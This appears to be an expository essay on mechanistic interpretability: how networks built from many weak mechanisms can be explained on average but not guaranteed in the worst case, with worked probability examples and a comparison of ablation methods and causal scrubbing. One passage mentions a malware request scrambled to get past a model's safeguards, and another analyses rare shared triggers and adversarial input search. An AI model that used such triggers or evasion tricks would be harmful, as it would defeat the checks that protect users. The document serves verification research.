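# Average-case explanations and worst-case guarantees for neural networks built from many weak mechanisms

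## Networks with many weak mechanisms, and three kinds of claim about them

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets by making repeated small corrections on examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have found networks that seem to work through a few clear mechanisms and more small ones than anyone could describe one by one. A statistical account of the small ones often predicts ordinary behaviour well, but it gives much weaker grounds for a claim about every possible input, the kind of claim needed to be sure that a network will never do some particular thing.

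### Weights, activations and margins

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. A classifier is a network that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Its last layer produces one number per answer, called a logit, and the network chooses the answer with the highest logit. A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token (a word, a word fragment or a number) from its vocabulary.

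Write $z_k(x)$ for the logit of answer $k$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the right answer. The margin is the gap between the right answer and its nearest rival:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

The network is right when the margin is positive, and the size of the margin is the amount of disturbance the answer can absorb.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons, $\sum_n a_n(x)\,v_n$, where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is a fixed vector of weights. Because the output is a sum, we can calculate how much each neuron adds to the margin. If we ignore its effects through later layers, a neuron adds its activation times a number that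 depends on how much $v_n$ favours the right answer over the rival.

A mechanistic explanation names parts of the network, states what each part computes and shows how the parts together produce the output. It often takes the form of a circuit, which Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* defines as a subgraph of the model's computation responsible for some behaviour. In the networks at issue here, the margin looks roughly like this:

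$$m(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{\text{few}} s_j(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{\text{very many}} w_i(x)$$

The $s_j$ are strong mechanisms that a researcher can find and describe. Each $w_i$ is a weak mechanism, one of very many components or learned rules that each shift the output slightly on some inputs. An explanation's unexplained remainder is everything in the computation that the explanation leaves out, which usually includes most of the weak terms. These terms tend to cancel on ordinary inputs, but they are not guaranteed to cancel on every input.

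### An early example from arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights that reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find the parts that mattered, they ran the model on one prompt, replaced one part's activation with its value on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) carry the operands and the operator to the last position of the prompt, where the MLP layers from about the sixteenth onward produce the answer.

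To check that these parts suffice, the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with their averages over arithmetic prompts (mean ablation). They then divided the correct answer's logit by the largest logit. On a scale where 0 is the network with every component ablated and 1 is the intact network, the circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operators. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for a high score.

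Most of these neurons follow a rough rule. One raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180 when the true difference lies in that range, and another responds to differences divisible by 8. No single rule picks out 158 as the answer to "226 - 68 =", but many of them each raise its logit a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons of one rule type, accuracy on the prompts that fit the rule fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, because the other rules still supported the right answer.

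The description still leaves out a good deal. The researchers could assign a rule to 91 per cent of the 3,200 most influential neurons per operator, but nearly 300 had no pattern that a person could name. The labels are also loose, because a neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60 per cent of its strongest inputs fitted it, so up to 40 per cent may not fit. The test shows that fixing the other 98.5 per cent of neurons in the later layers at their averages has little effect on average, but not what those neurons do on any particular prompt. The score of 0.96 comes only from prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes the 3 per cent of additions and 16 per cent of multiplications that it got wrong.

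In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons behind them on average, but together those neurons pushed the right answer slightly less. The sample is small and the difference slight, but if this holds generally, an arithmetic mistake in this model need not come from a single broken part.

Later work has found more structure in the bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them by combining rotations, a procedure called the Clock algorithm. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They transplanted one group's activations from another sum into Llama 3 8B and checked whether only the intended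 digit changed. This happened in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds, so the digit account is incomplete too. It also involves far more of the network than Nikankin and colleagues' account, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons per layer. This is partly because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by how well they distinguish digit sums, while Nikankin and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer.

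*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) then showed that a small core of the same neurons handles sums written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems, although only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same rule labels in all three. These accounts are largely compatible. Together they suggest that what remains unexplained depends on the explanation as much as on the network, since one method may find structure in what another leaves unexplained.

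### How much circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Arithmetic is an easy case, because a researcher can plot a neuron's activation on every pair of operands. For general text, the unexplained remainder is larger. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a "replacement model" in which millions of features stand in for the MLP layers. Features are units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, an error node holds the difference. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them.

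In the largest versions, the features reproduced the original activations with an average normalised error of about 11.5 per cent in a small 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. Such errors compound from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model on its features alone, without error nodes, its top prediction matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. They had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would be higher on easy text. In one sample graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes.

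*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reports that the method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" the team tried. By the paper's own account, even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These figures cover one method and one model in March 2025, and better features should raise them. It is less clear whether the error term can be understood. The Alignment Forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* says that newer methods have improved the readable features without progress on understanding the error, which might be irreducible.

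A graph can be useful without being fully readable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that uses the structural features of such graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. The patterns that indicate errors differ between kinds of task, so the classifier's success has been shown only on the distributions its builders tried.

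### One classifier, three claims

"The network works" can mean at least three things, which differ in their quantifiers. Take a hypothetical network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 300, built as a classifier whose answers are number tokens. Let $S$ be the set of all 90,601 possible pairs, and let $D$ be the distribution that picks each pair with equal probability. Let $B$ be the set of pairs on which something bad happens, such as an answer that is off by 100 or more.

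An average-case claim is a statement about mean behaviour over a stated distribution. Accuracy is the usual example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{m(x) > 0\}\big] \geq 0.999$$

A tail probability is the probability, under a stated input distribution, of a rare output or event, and a claim about it puts a ceiling on that probability:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[x \in B] \leq \varepsilon$$

A worst-case guarantee is a proven statement that holds for every input in a stated set:

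$$\forall x \in S:\; x \notin B$$

Accuracy is also a probability (one minus the chance of an error), but a modest random test is enough to measure it well. The bad event may be so rare that it never occurs in any test of feasible size.

Suppose the adder is 99.9 per cent accurate, which means about 91 wrong pairs. If all 91 answers are off by one, $B$ is empty and the worst-case statement is true. If 90 are off by one and the network answers 999 to "2 + 2", the tail probability is 1 in 90,601 and the worst-case statement is false. If all 91 are wildly wrong, the tail probability is about 1 in 1,000, the highest this accuracy allows. The accuracy therefore limits the tail probability but does not determine whether the worst-case statement is true. Testing a random sample would probably not settle it either, because in the second case 1,000 random pairs have about a 1.1 per cent chance of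 including the one bad pair.

The adder can be checked by running all 90,601 pairs, which is a proof but gives little insight. This is infeasible for text, since a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allows $10^{100}$ inputs. With that many inputs, it is also impractical to derive a worst-case guarantee from a tail bound, although the inference is valid. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the probability of every input in $S$, then $B$ must be empty, but for prompts of that length $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $10^{-100}$.

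### How a rare failure becomes common

Both the average-case claim and the tail probability hold for $D$ and for no other distribution. If the inputs start to come from $D'$ instead, all that carries over is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D'}[x \in B] \;\leq\; r \cdot \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B], \qquad r = \max_x \frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

where $r$ measures how much more often $D'$ produces some input than $D$ did. Suppose somebody puts the adder into a script that computes "2 + 2" every night. Then $r$ is 90,601, and a failure that had a probability of 1 in 90,601 happens every time. The network has not changed at all.

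Real models show milder versions of this. Llama 3 8B scored 100 per cent on three-digit additions that Baeumel and colleagues chose so that no digit carries, and 97 per cent on a broader set of sums used by Nikankin and colleagues, though the prompts also differed in other ways. In a cleaner comparison, Naganna and colleagues gave the model the same 2,520 multiplications in three forms. It got 96.9 per cent right as Python code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent as word problems, so it failed about eleven times as often on word problems as on code. The mechanisms for the right answer were still mostly in place. When the model had failed on a problem in symbols but solved it in another form, copying over the shared neurons' activations from the solved form corrected 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications and over 97 per cent of the additions and subtractions.

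Searching for bad inputs is the extreme case of a changed distribution. The searcher varies a prompt, keeps the changes that bring the margin closer to zero, and repeats, rather than sampling from $D$. The rarity of the failure under $D$ protects the network only to the extent that it makes this search longer. Once the search succeeds, the searcher can reuse the input as often as they like, or publish it.

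The same shift affects explanations, because researchers also fit and score them on a distribution. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware in which the spelling and capitals had been scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. This is only one example, and it is unsurprising because the features came from more ordinary text, but an attacker would try this sort of input.

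Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that never activate together on ordinary data. They treat these weights as interference and filter them out using statistics on which features do activate together. This is reasonable for describing normal behaviour, but if an unusual input activated two such features at once, the connection between them would take effect, and the filtered description would omit it.

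## Why small contributions cancel on average and can still add up

A margin can be larger than any one of the weak terms $w_i(x)$ and still be overcome by their sum when enough of them reduce it on the same input. How often that happens depends on how the terms vary together across inputs. Even a very small dependence between them can change the failure rate by many orders of magnitude.

### Ten thousand contributions of one hundredth

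Suppose a classifier's strong mechanisms put the right answer's logit 10 above the next highest on every input. The classifier also has 10,000 weak mechanisms, and each adds either +0.01 or −0.01 to the right answer's logit, depending on the input. Call the sum of these contributions $S(x)$. The classifier fails when $S(x) \leq -10$, because the margin is then gone. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a real network.

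Each weak mechanism is a fixed function of the input, so the only randomness comes from drawing the input from the distribution $D$. Write $n$ for the number of terms and $e$ for their size, and suppose that each term is positive on half the inputs. The average of $S$ is then zero. Its variance, the average squared distance from zero, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)$$

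Each $\mathrm{Var}(w_i)$ equals $e^2$. The covariance of two terms is the average of their product, which is positive if they tend to have the same sign on the same input. If the terms are independent, every covariance is zero, so $S$ has variance $e^2n$. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, $e\sqrt{n}$, or 1 in the example. If all the terms are negative on the same input, $S$ is $-en$, or −100.

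The gap between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ widens as networks grow. With a million terms of the same size, the standard deviation would be 10 and the worst case 10,000.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms of similar size roughly follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). The textbook by Vershynin, *High-Dimensional Probability*, gives simple limits on the probability that a standard normal variable $g$ exceeds $t$:

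$$\frac{t}{t^2+1}\cdot\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\leq\; \Pr[g \geq t] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The margin of 10 is ten standard deviations, and at $t = 10$ the two limits are both about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. By this estimate, the classifier would essentially never fail. But it fails if 5,500 of the 10,000 terms are negative instead of the usual 5,000 or so, which is far from full alignment.

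### How little dependence it takes

Now give every pair of terms a correlation of 0.01, so that any two have the same sign on 50.5 per cent of inputs instead of 50. Each pair adds almost nothing to the variance, but there are about 50 million pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = ne^2\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big] = 1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 101$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, so the margin is now only one standard deviation wide. If the sum still follows a bell curve, the classifier fails on about 16 per cent of inputs. This could happen if some general property of the input, such as its topic, shifted the share of negative terms, so that the share varied around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.0003 would double the original standard deviation and raise the failure rate to about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

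A correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect in any single pair, because distinguishing it from sampling noise takes tens of thousands of inputs. But when correlation of this size is broad, a few dozen inputs are enough to see that $S$ typically ranges over tens instead of ones. The classifier would also get one answer in six wrong, so ordinary testing would catch the problem.

A rare shared trigger is much harder to catch. Suppose that one input in a million contains some unusual string that makes every weak term negative, and that the terms are independent on all other inputs. On the triggering inputs $S$ is −100, so the variance becomes

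$$\mathrm{Var}(S) \approx (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 1 + 10^{-6} \times 100^2 \approx 1.01$$

The correlation between any two terms is about one in a million, and the standard deviation has risen by half a per cent. The failure rate is now at least $10^{-6}$, more than $10^{17}$ times the original rate.

Even the half per cent of extra variance doesn't show up in most samples, because it comes entirely from the triggering inputs. A sample of 20,000 inputs has only a 2 per cent chance of including one.

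The trigger doesn't have to control every term either. If it makes 1,000 of them negative and doesn't affect the other 9,000, $S$ averages −10 on the triggering inputs and the classifier fails on about half of them. The trigger adds only 0.0001 to the variance. Such a trigger is plausible in a neural network because the weak mechanisms all receive the same input, and many of them take their values from the same earlier activations.

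### What the standard inequalities assume

Concentration inequalities are theorems that limit how often a random quantity is far from its average. Each one holds only under its own assumptions. The main ones give the following results for the example.

| Result | What it assumes about the terms | Failure rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rüger's bound | Each is negative on half the inputs | At most 10/11, about 91% |
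| Chebyshev's inequality | The sum has a known, finite variance (here 1, as when no pair is correlated) | At most 1/100 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | All are independent, with a known range | At most about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| Berry–Esseen theorem | All are independent, with the same distribution and a finite third moment | Within about 0.005 of the normal figure |

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives Rüger's bound as the tightest possible when the terms may depend on one another in any way. The failure rate reaches 91 per cent if exactly 5,500 terms are negative on ten inputs out of eleven, making the classifier fail, and none are negative on the eleventh. Each term is still negative half the time. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the failure rate from knowing that every weak mechanism is unbiased.

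Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. If $S$ were 10 or more away from zero on more than 1 per cent of inputs, those inputs alone would push the average of $S^2$ above 1, so the bound is 1 per cent. The one-sided version, which suits the example better, gives a bound of 1/101.

Uncorrelated terms need not behave much better than this. Ramachandra and Natarajan derive the exact maximum failure probability for pairwise independent terms, and with the example's numbers it is again 1/101. In the distribution that attains it, exactly 4,995 terms are negative on 100 inputs out of 101, and exactly 5,500 are negative on the remaining one, with the negative terms chosen at random each time. $S$ is then −10 on that one input and +0.1 on the others, which looks even steadier than a sum of fully independent terms would. A researcher could therefore find no correlation in any of the 50 million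 pairs and still face a failure rate of about 1 per cent.

The same method can give a tighter bound when the terms are independent in every group of three or more. But 10,000 terms already form more than $10^{11}$ groups of three.

Hoeffding's inequality does much better because it assumes that all the terms are independent together. Its proof shows where the assumption matters. For any positive number $\lambda$, the quantity $e^{-\lambda S}$ is at least $e^{10\lambda}$ whenever $S \leq -10$, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the average of $e^{-\lambda S}$ divided by $e^{10\lambda}$:

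$$\Pr[S \leq -10] \;\leq\; e^{-10\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda S}\big] \;=\; e^{-10\lambda}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda w_i}\big] \;\leq\; e^{-10\lambda + \lambda^2/2}$$

The equality in the middle holds because the terms are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The last step holds because each average is at most $\exp(\lambda^2 e^2/2)$, where $e^2$ is the squared size of a term, 0.0001. The bound is smallest at $\lambda = 10$, where it equals $\exp(-50)$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

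With the shared trigger, the product formula no longer holds. The proof requires the average of $e^{-10S}$ to be at most $\exp(50)$. The triggering inputs are too rare to affect the variance, but they alone contribute $10^{-6} \times \exp(1000)$ to this average, which is nearly all of it.

### A good fit in the middle and a bad one in the tail

For a sum of $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees that the true probability of falling below any threshold differs from the normal approximation by at most $C\beta/\sqrt{n}$. Here $C$ is a universal constant, and $\beta$ is the average cubed size of a term measured in its own standard deviations. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use $C = 0.4690$, which is valid for every $n$. In the example $\beta$ is 1, so with 10,000 terms the error is at most 0.0047.

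That is a good approximation for ordinary purposes. In the tail, the theorem guarantees only that the failure rate is no more than about 0.0047, because the normal value of $8 \times 10^{-24}$ is negligible beside the error the theorem allows. A better constant would hardly help, since no universal $C$ can be below about 0.4097. The classifier would need around $10^{45}$ weak mechanisms for the theorem alone to support a failure rate near $10^{-23}$.

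The error does occur, though in the middle of the distribution. As Vershynin explains, the probability that exactly half of $n$ fair coin flips come up heads is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. In the example, $S$ is therefore exactly zero on about 0.8 per cent of inputs, while a continuous bell curve gives any single value a probability of zero. The curve must therefore be off by about 0.4 percentage points on one side of zero or the other. The Berry–Esseen theorem allows the same error at every threshold, even where the quantity of interest is far smaller than the error.

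For rare events, what matters is the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, translated in 2018), studied this ratio because insurers needed to know the probability of very large total claims. He proved that for independent terms with suitably light tails, the ratio at $x$ standard deviations is approximately

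$$\exp\!\left(\frac{x^3}{\sqrt{n}}\,\lambda\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is now a power series that depends on the distribution of the individual terms. The formula holds for $x$ well below $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. The coin-flip example is an especially favourable case, because its symmetry removes the leading part of the series. An exact calculation gives a failure rate within about 2 per cent of the normal figure, even ten standard deviations out.

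Failure can be much more likely for other independent sums. Suppose that each of the 10,000 mechanisms is active on 0.1 per cent of inputs and subtracts 0.316 from the logit when active, with a constant offset to keep the average at zero. About ten mechanisms are active on a typical input, and the standard deviation is again 1. The classifier now fails when 42 or more are active, which has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. That is about five billion times the probability under a normal distribution, even though the mechanisms are independent. The distribution of the sum looks roughly normal near its mean but has a heavier tail far below it.

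Hoeffding's inequality is almost useless for this version. Its bound is 0.82 because it accounts for how large each contribution can be but not how rarely it occurs. Chernoff's inequality uses the activation probability and gives a bound of about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Both inequalities still assume that the contributions are independent.

The normal curve can also be too pessimistic. $S$ can never go below −100, so with a margin of 101 the classifier could not fail, but the normal curve would still give failure a positive probability. Accurate tail estimates are also possible under some forms of dependence. Shao, Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation*, proved results of Cramér's kind for some dependent systems, including the Curie–Weiss model, a simplified magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. These results need an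 explicit mathematical model of the dependence, which is missing for a network's unexplained remainder.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Testing avoids assumptions about how the terms combine, since it observes whether the whole network fails. Suppose that we draw $N$ inputs independently from $D$ and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, such a record has probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

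$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million such tests, and lowering it to $10^{-23}$ would take $3 \times 10^{23}$, or more than nine million years at a billion tests a second. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but we cannot tell this from the record of passes and failures.

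Recording the value of $S$ on every test and fitting a normal curve does not get past this limit, because the sample covers only the middle of the distribution. Vershynin notes that the farthest of $N$ normal draws typically lies about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.3 for 10,000 draws and 5.3 for a million. Using the fitted curve at ten standard deviations is extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on the untested assumption that the distribution stays normal that far out.

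A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99 per cent chance of missing the shared trigger. A sample with no failures therefore favours the hypothesis of no trigger by a factor of only 1.01, even though the failure rate is $10^{-6}$ with the trigger and $8 \times 10^{-24}$ without it.

A failure rate of one in a million can matter in practice because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries, that rate means a thousand failures daily. The $3/N$ bound also holds only for $D$. The inputs may shift away from $D$, which is one reason Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling.

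### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The figure of −100 depends on some input making every term negative, and there may be no such input. Ten thousand signs can form $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns, or about $10^{3010}$, while the earlier example of 20-token prompts has only $10^{100}$ inputs. Nearly all of the patterns therefore never occur on prompts of that length.

If the signs behaved like fresh coin flips on each new input, the most extreme value of $S$ over $M$ possible inputs would be about $e\sqrt{n} \times \sqrt{2\ln M}$. For a classifier with only 90,601 inputs, the same number as the adder in the previous section, this would be about 4.8. The expected number of failing inputs would be around $10^{-18}$, so the worst-case statement would almost certainly be true. For the 20-token prompts, the most extreme value would be about 21, which is far below 100 but more than twice the margin.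 The expected number of failing prompts would be about $8 \times 10^{76}$. These would make up less than one prompt in $10^{23}$, so random testing would never find one, although a directed search might.

The signs of contributions in real networks are not random, and the worst case can be worse than this estimate if mechanisms share a trigger, or better if their conditions are incompatible. For example, one neuron in the arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues described responds to answers between 150 and 180. If another responded only to answers between 200 and 230, no input could properly satisfy both rules, so a bound that added their largest effects together would include a case that cannot happen.

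To replace −100 with a figure closer to zero, a proof has to establish such facts about the particular network. It cannot rely on typical cancellation, because a worst-case guarantee must also hold for inputs on which the terms don't cancel. Small error terms with no known pattern can therefore make a formal bound very loose, even if no input comes close to aligning them.

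## Replacing the unexplained parts by their mean, by random values or by the worst values

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network by ablation. They overwrite the activations of the parts the explanation leaves out and check whether the network still performs well. If it does, they conclude that the explained parts are enough. The strength of this conclusion depends on the replacement values, because each choice of values reflects a different assumption about whether small contributions can add up rather than cancel.

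### Four kinds of replacement

Let $A$ be the unexplained remainder of a network and $A(x)$ its activation on input $x$. Write $f(x,a)$ for the network's score on $x$ when somebody has set $A$ to the value $a$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true accuracy is then the average of $f(x,A(x))$. The four ablations estimate it as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x,\bar a)\big], \quad \bar a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]\\
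\text{resample:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[f(x,A(x'))\big]\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x,a)\big]\\
\text{pessimal:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(x,a)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the distribution $D$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of allowed values that must include every value $A$ takes on the inputs in question.

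A good score under mean ablation supports the claim that an altered network, with $A$ fixed at its mean, would do well on average. The mean may be a value that $A$ never takes, and fixing $A$ removes all of its variation, including any that causes errors. The 0.96 reported for the arithmetic circuit of Nikankin and colleagues is a mean-ablation score.

Resample ablation replaces $A$'s value with the value it takes on an unrelated input. A good score supports the claim that the behaviour doesn't depend on any information $A$ carries about the particular input, and that the usual spread of $A$'s values does little harm on average.

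Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes it as a measure of how much a component matters. A replacement deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. With spoofing, later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of values unlike anything in training. No replacement chosen independently of the input can beat the best constant, because the expected performance of a random replacement is an average over constants, which cannot exceed the performance of the best one.

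To measure spoofing, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling. Most of the damage under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. This makes optimal ablation a good measure of a component's importance, but a poor basis for a safety claim because it uses the constant that does the least damage.

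Of the four ablations, only pessimal ablation gives a lower bound on the true accuracy. The true value $A(x)$ is always among the allowed values, so the minimum on each input is at most the true score. If the minimum is 1 for every input in a set $S$, this is a worst-case guarantee for $S$. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a proof about a network as a pessimal ablation of whatever the explanation leaves out.

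### A margin of five and two unexplained parts

Suppose the explained part of a classifier gives the right answer a margin of 5 on every input. Two unexplained parts each add +3 or −3 to that margin, equally often. The classifier fails only when both add −3, which brings the margin to −1.

Joint resampling takes the values of two parts from the same random input, while separate resampling draws a new random input for each part.

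| Relation between the parts | True accuracy | Mean | Joint resampling | Separate resampling | Pessimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always cancel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| They always agree | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0% |

Mean ablation sets both parts to zero, so it gives 100 per cent both for a perfect classifier and for one that fails half the time. Optimal ablation would also give 100 per cent in both rows. Resampling the parts separately breaks the relation between them, so a quarter of the draws have both at −3 whatever the relation was. The resulting score is too low in the first row and too high in the second.

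Pessimal ablation sets both parts to −3 on every input. The resulting lower bound of zero is correct but useless in both rows, and in the first row it depends on a combination that never occurs. A researcher who proved that the parts always have opposite signs could remove that combination from the allowed set, and the bound would rise to 100 per cent.

Joint resampling matches the true accuracy here only because the explained margin is the same on every input. Suppose the parts always agree, and the explained margin is 3 when they are negative and 7 when they are positive. The total margin is then −3 or 13, and the true accuracy is 50 per cent. Joint resampling combines the explained margin of one input with the remainder of another, so it gives 75 per cent, because the classifier fails only when an explained margin of 3 is combined with a remainder of −6. If the explained margin is 7 when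 the parts are negative and 3 when they are positive, the true accuracy is 100 per cent, but joint resampling still gives 75 per cent. Pessimal ablation gives 50 per cent in both cases.

Even a correct average can hide errors on individual inputs. In the second row of the table, the jointly resampled classifier is right half the time, like the original, but on a random half of the inputs. The two classifiers are therefore both right or both wrong on only 50 per cent of inputs.

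The differences are more extreme for the classifier with 10,000 weak mechanisms and a shared trigger on one input in a million. Mean ablation gives a failure rate of zero. Separate resampling makes the terms independent, which removes the trigger's effect and makes the estimated failure rate far too low. Joint resampling gives the right rate in principle, but a sample of ordinary size would probably miss the trigger. Pessimal ablation makes every term negative and gives a failure rate of 100%.

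Every method except pessimal ablation can therefore overstate how well a network performs. Resampling is the more informative test of ordinary behaviour because it uses values that each part actually takes, but a rare failure barely changes the average result. Pessimal ablation accounts for every such failure, but it may also include many that no input could cause.

### Causal scrubbing

Most explanations describe what the important parts compute, as well as claiming that other parts are unimportant. Resampling can test these descriptions too, and *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a general method for doing so.

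The researcher first writes the explanation as a small graph of readable quantities and matches each one to a part of the network. Take a network that reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D computes whether either condition holds. A further part, C, doesn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

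1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the network's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the current one, draw a new input on which the matching quantity has the same value. For A, any input with a first number above 3 will do, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For all the unimportant parts that feed into the current one, draw one completely random input and use their activations on it.
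4. Treat each important part in the same way, using its newly drawn input as the reference, until you reach the network's inputs. Then compute the output from the substituted activations.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should leave average performance unchanged. The method makes all of them at once, so a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and is tested more strictly.

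Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored their explanations on a scale where 100 per cent is the intact network's loss and 0 per cent is its loss when the labels are shuffled. The first claim identified three attention heads that pass the important information to the output. Adding a claim about what two of those heads depend on gave a score of 88 per cent, and adding one about the third head instead gave 84 per cent. All the claims together scored 72 per cent, in a test that combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

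They also tested an account of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple hypothesis about a two-layer model recovered only 35 per cent of performance. This rose to 86 per cent when they let information flow through several additional paths. The test can thus show that an explanation is incomplete and help the researcher repair it.

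In step 3, all unimportant parts that feed into the same place share one random input, so that the score doesn't change when a researcher draws an attention layer as several nodes instead of one. Parts that feed into different places get separately sampled inputs, which destroys any correlation between them.

Sampling two sources of error separately can make a wrong explanation look better than it is. If the errors tend to push in the same direction, separate sampling reduces the variation of their sum. In the second row of the table, this raised the score from 50 to 75 per cent. To remedy this, Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. In the example, the adversary would point out that the two parts always agree, and the score would fall back to 50 per cent. They present this as a likely but unfinished solution.

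The meaning of an intermediate score is also unclear. In a comment on the post a few months later, one author admitted being confused about how to interpret the numbers and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. Buck Shlegeris, also a named author and possibly the same person, later wrote that the paper's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported that explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

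### How far a circuit's score depends on the ablation

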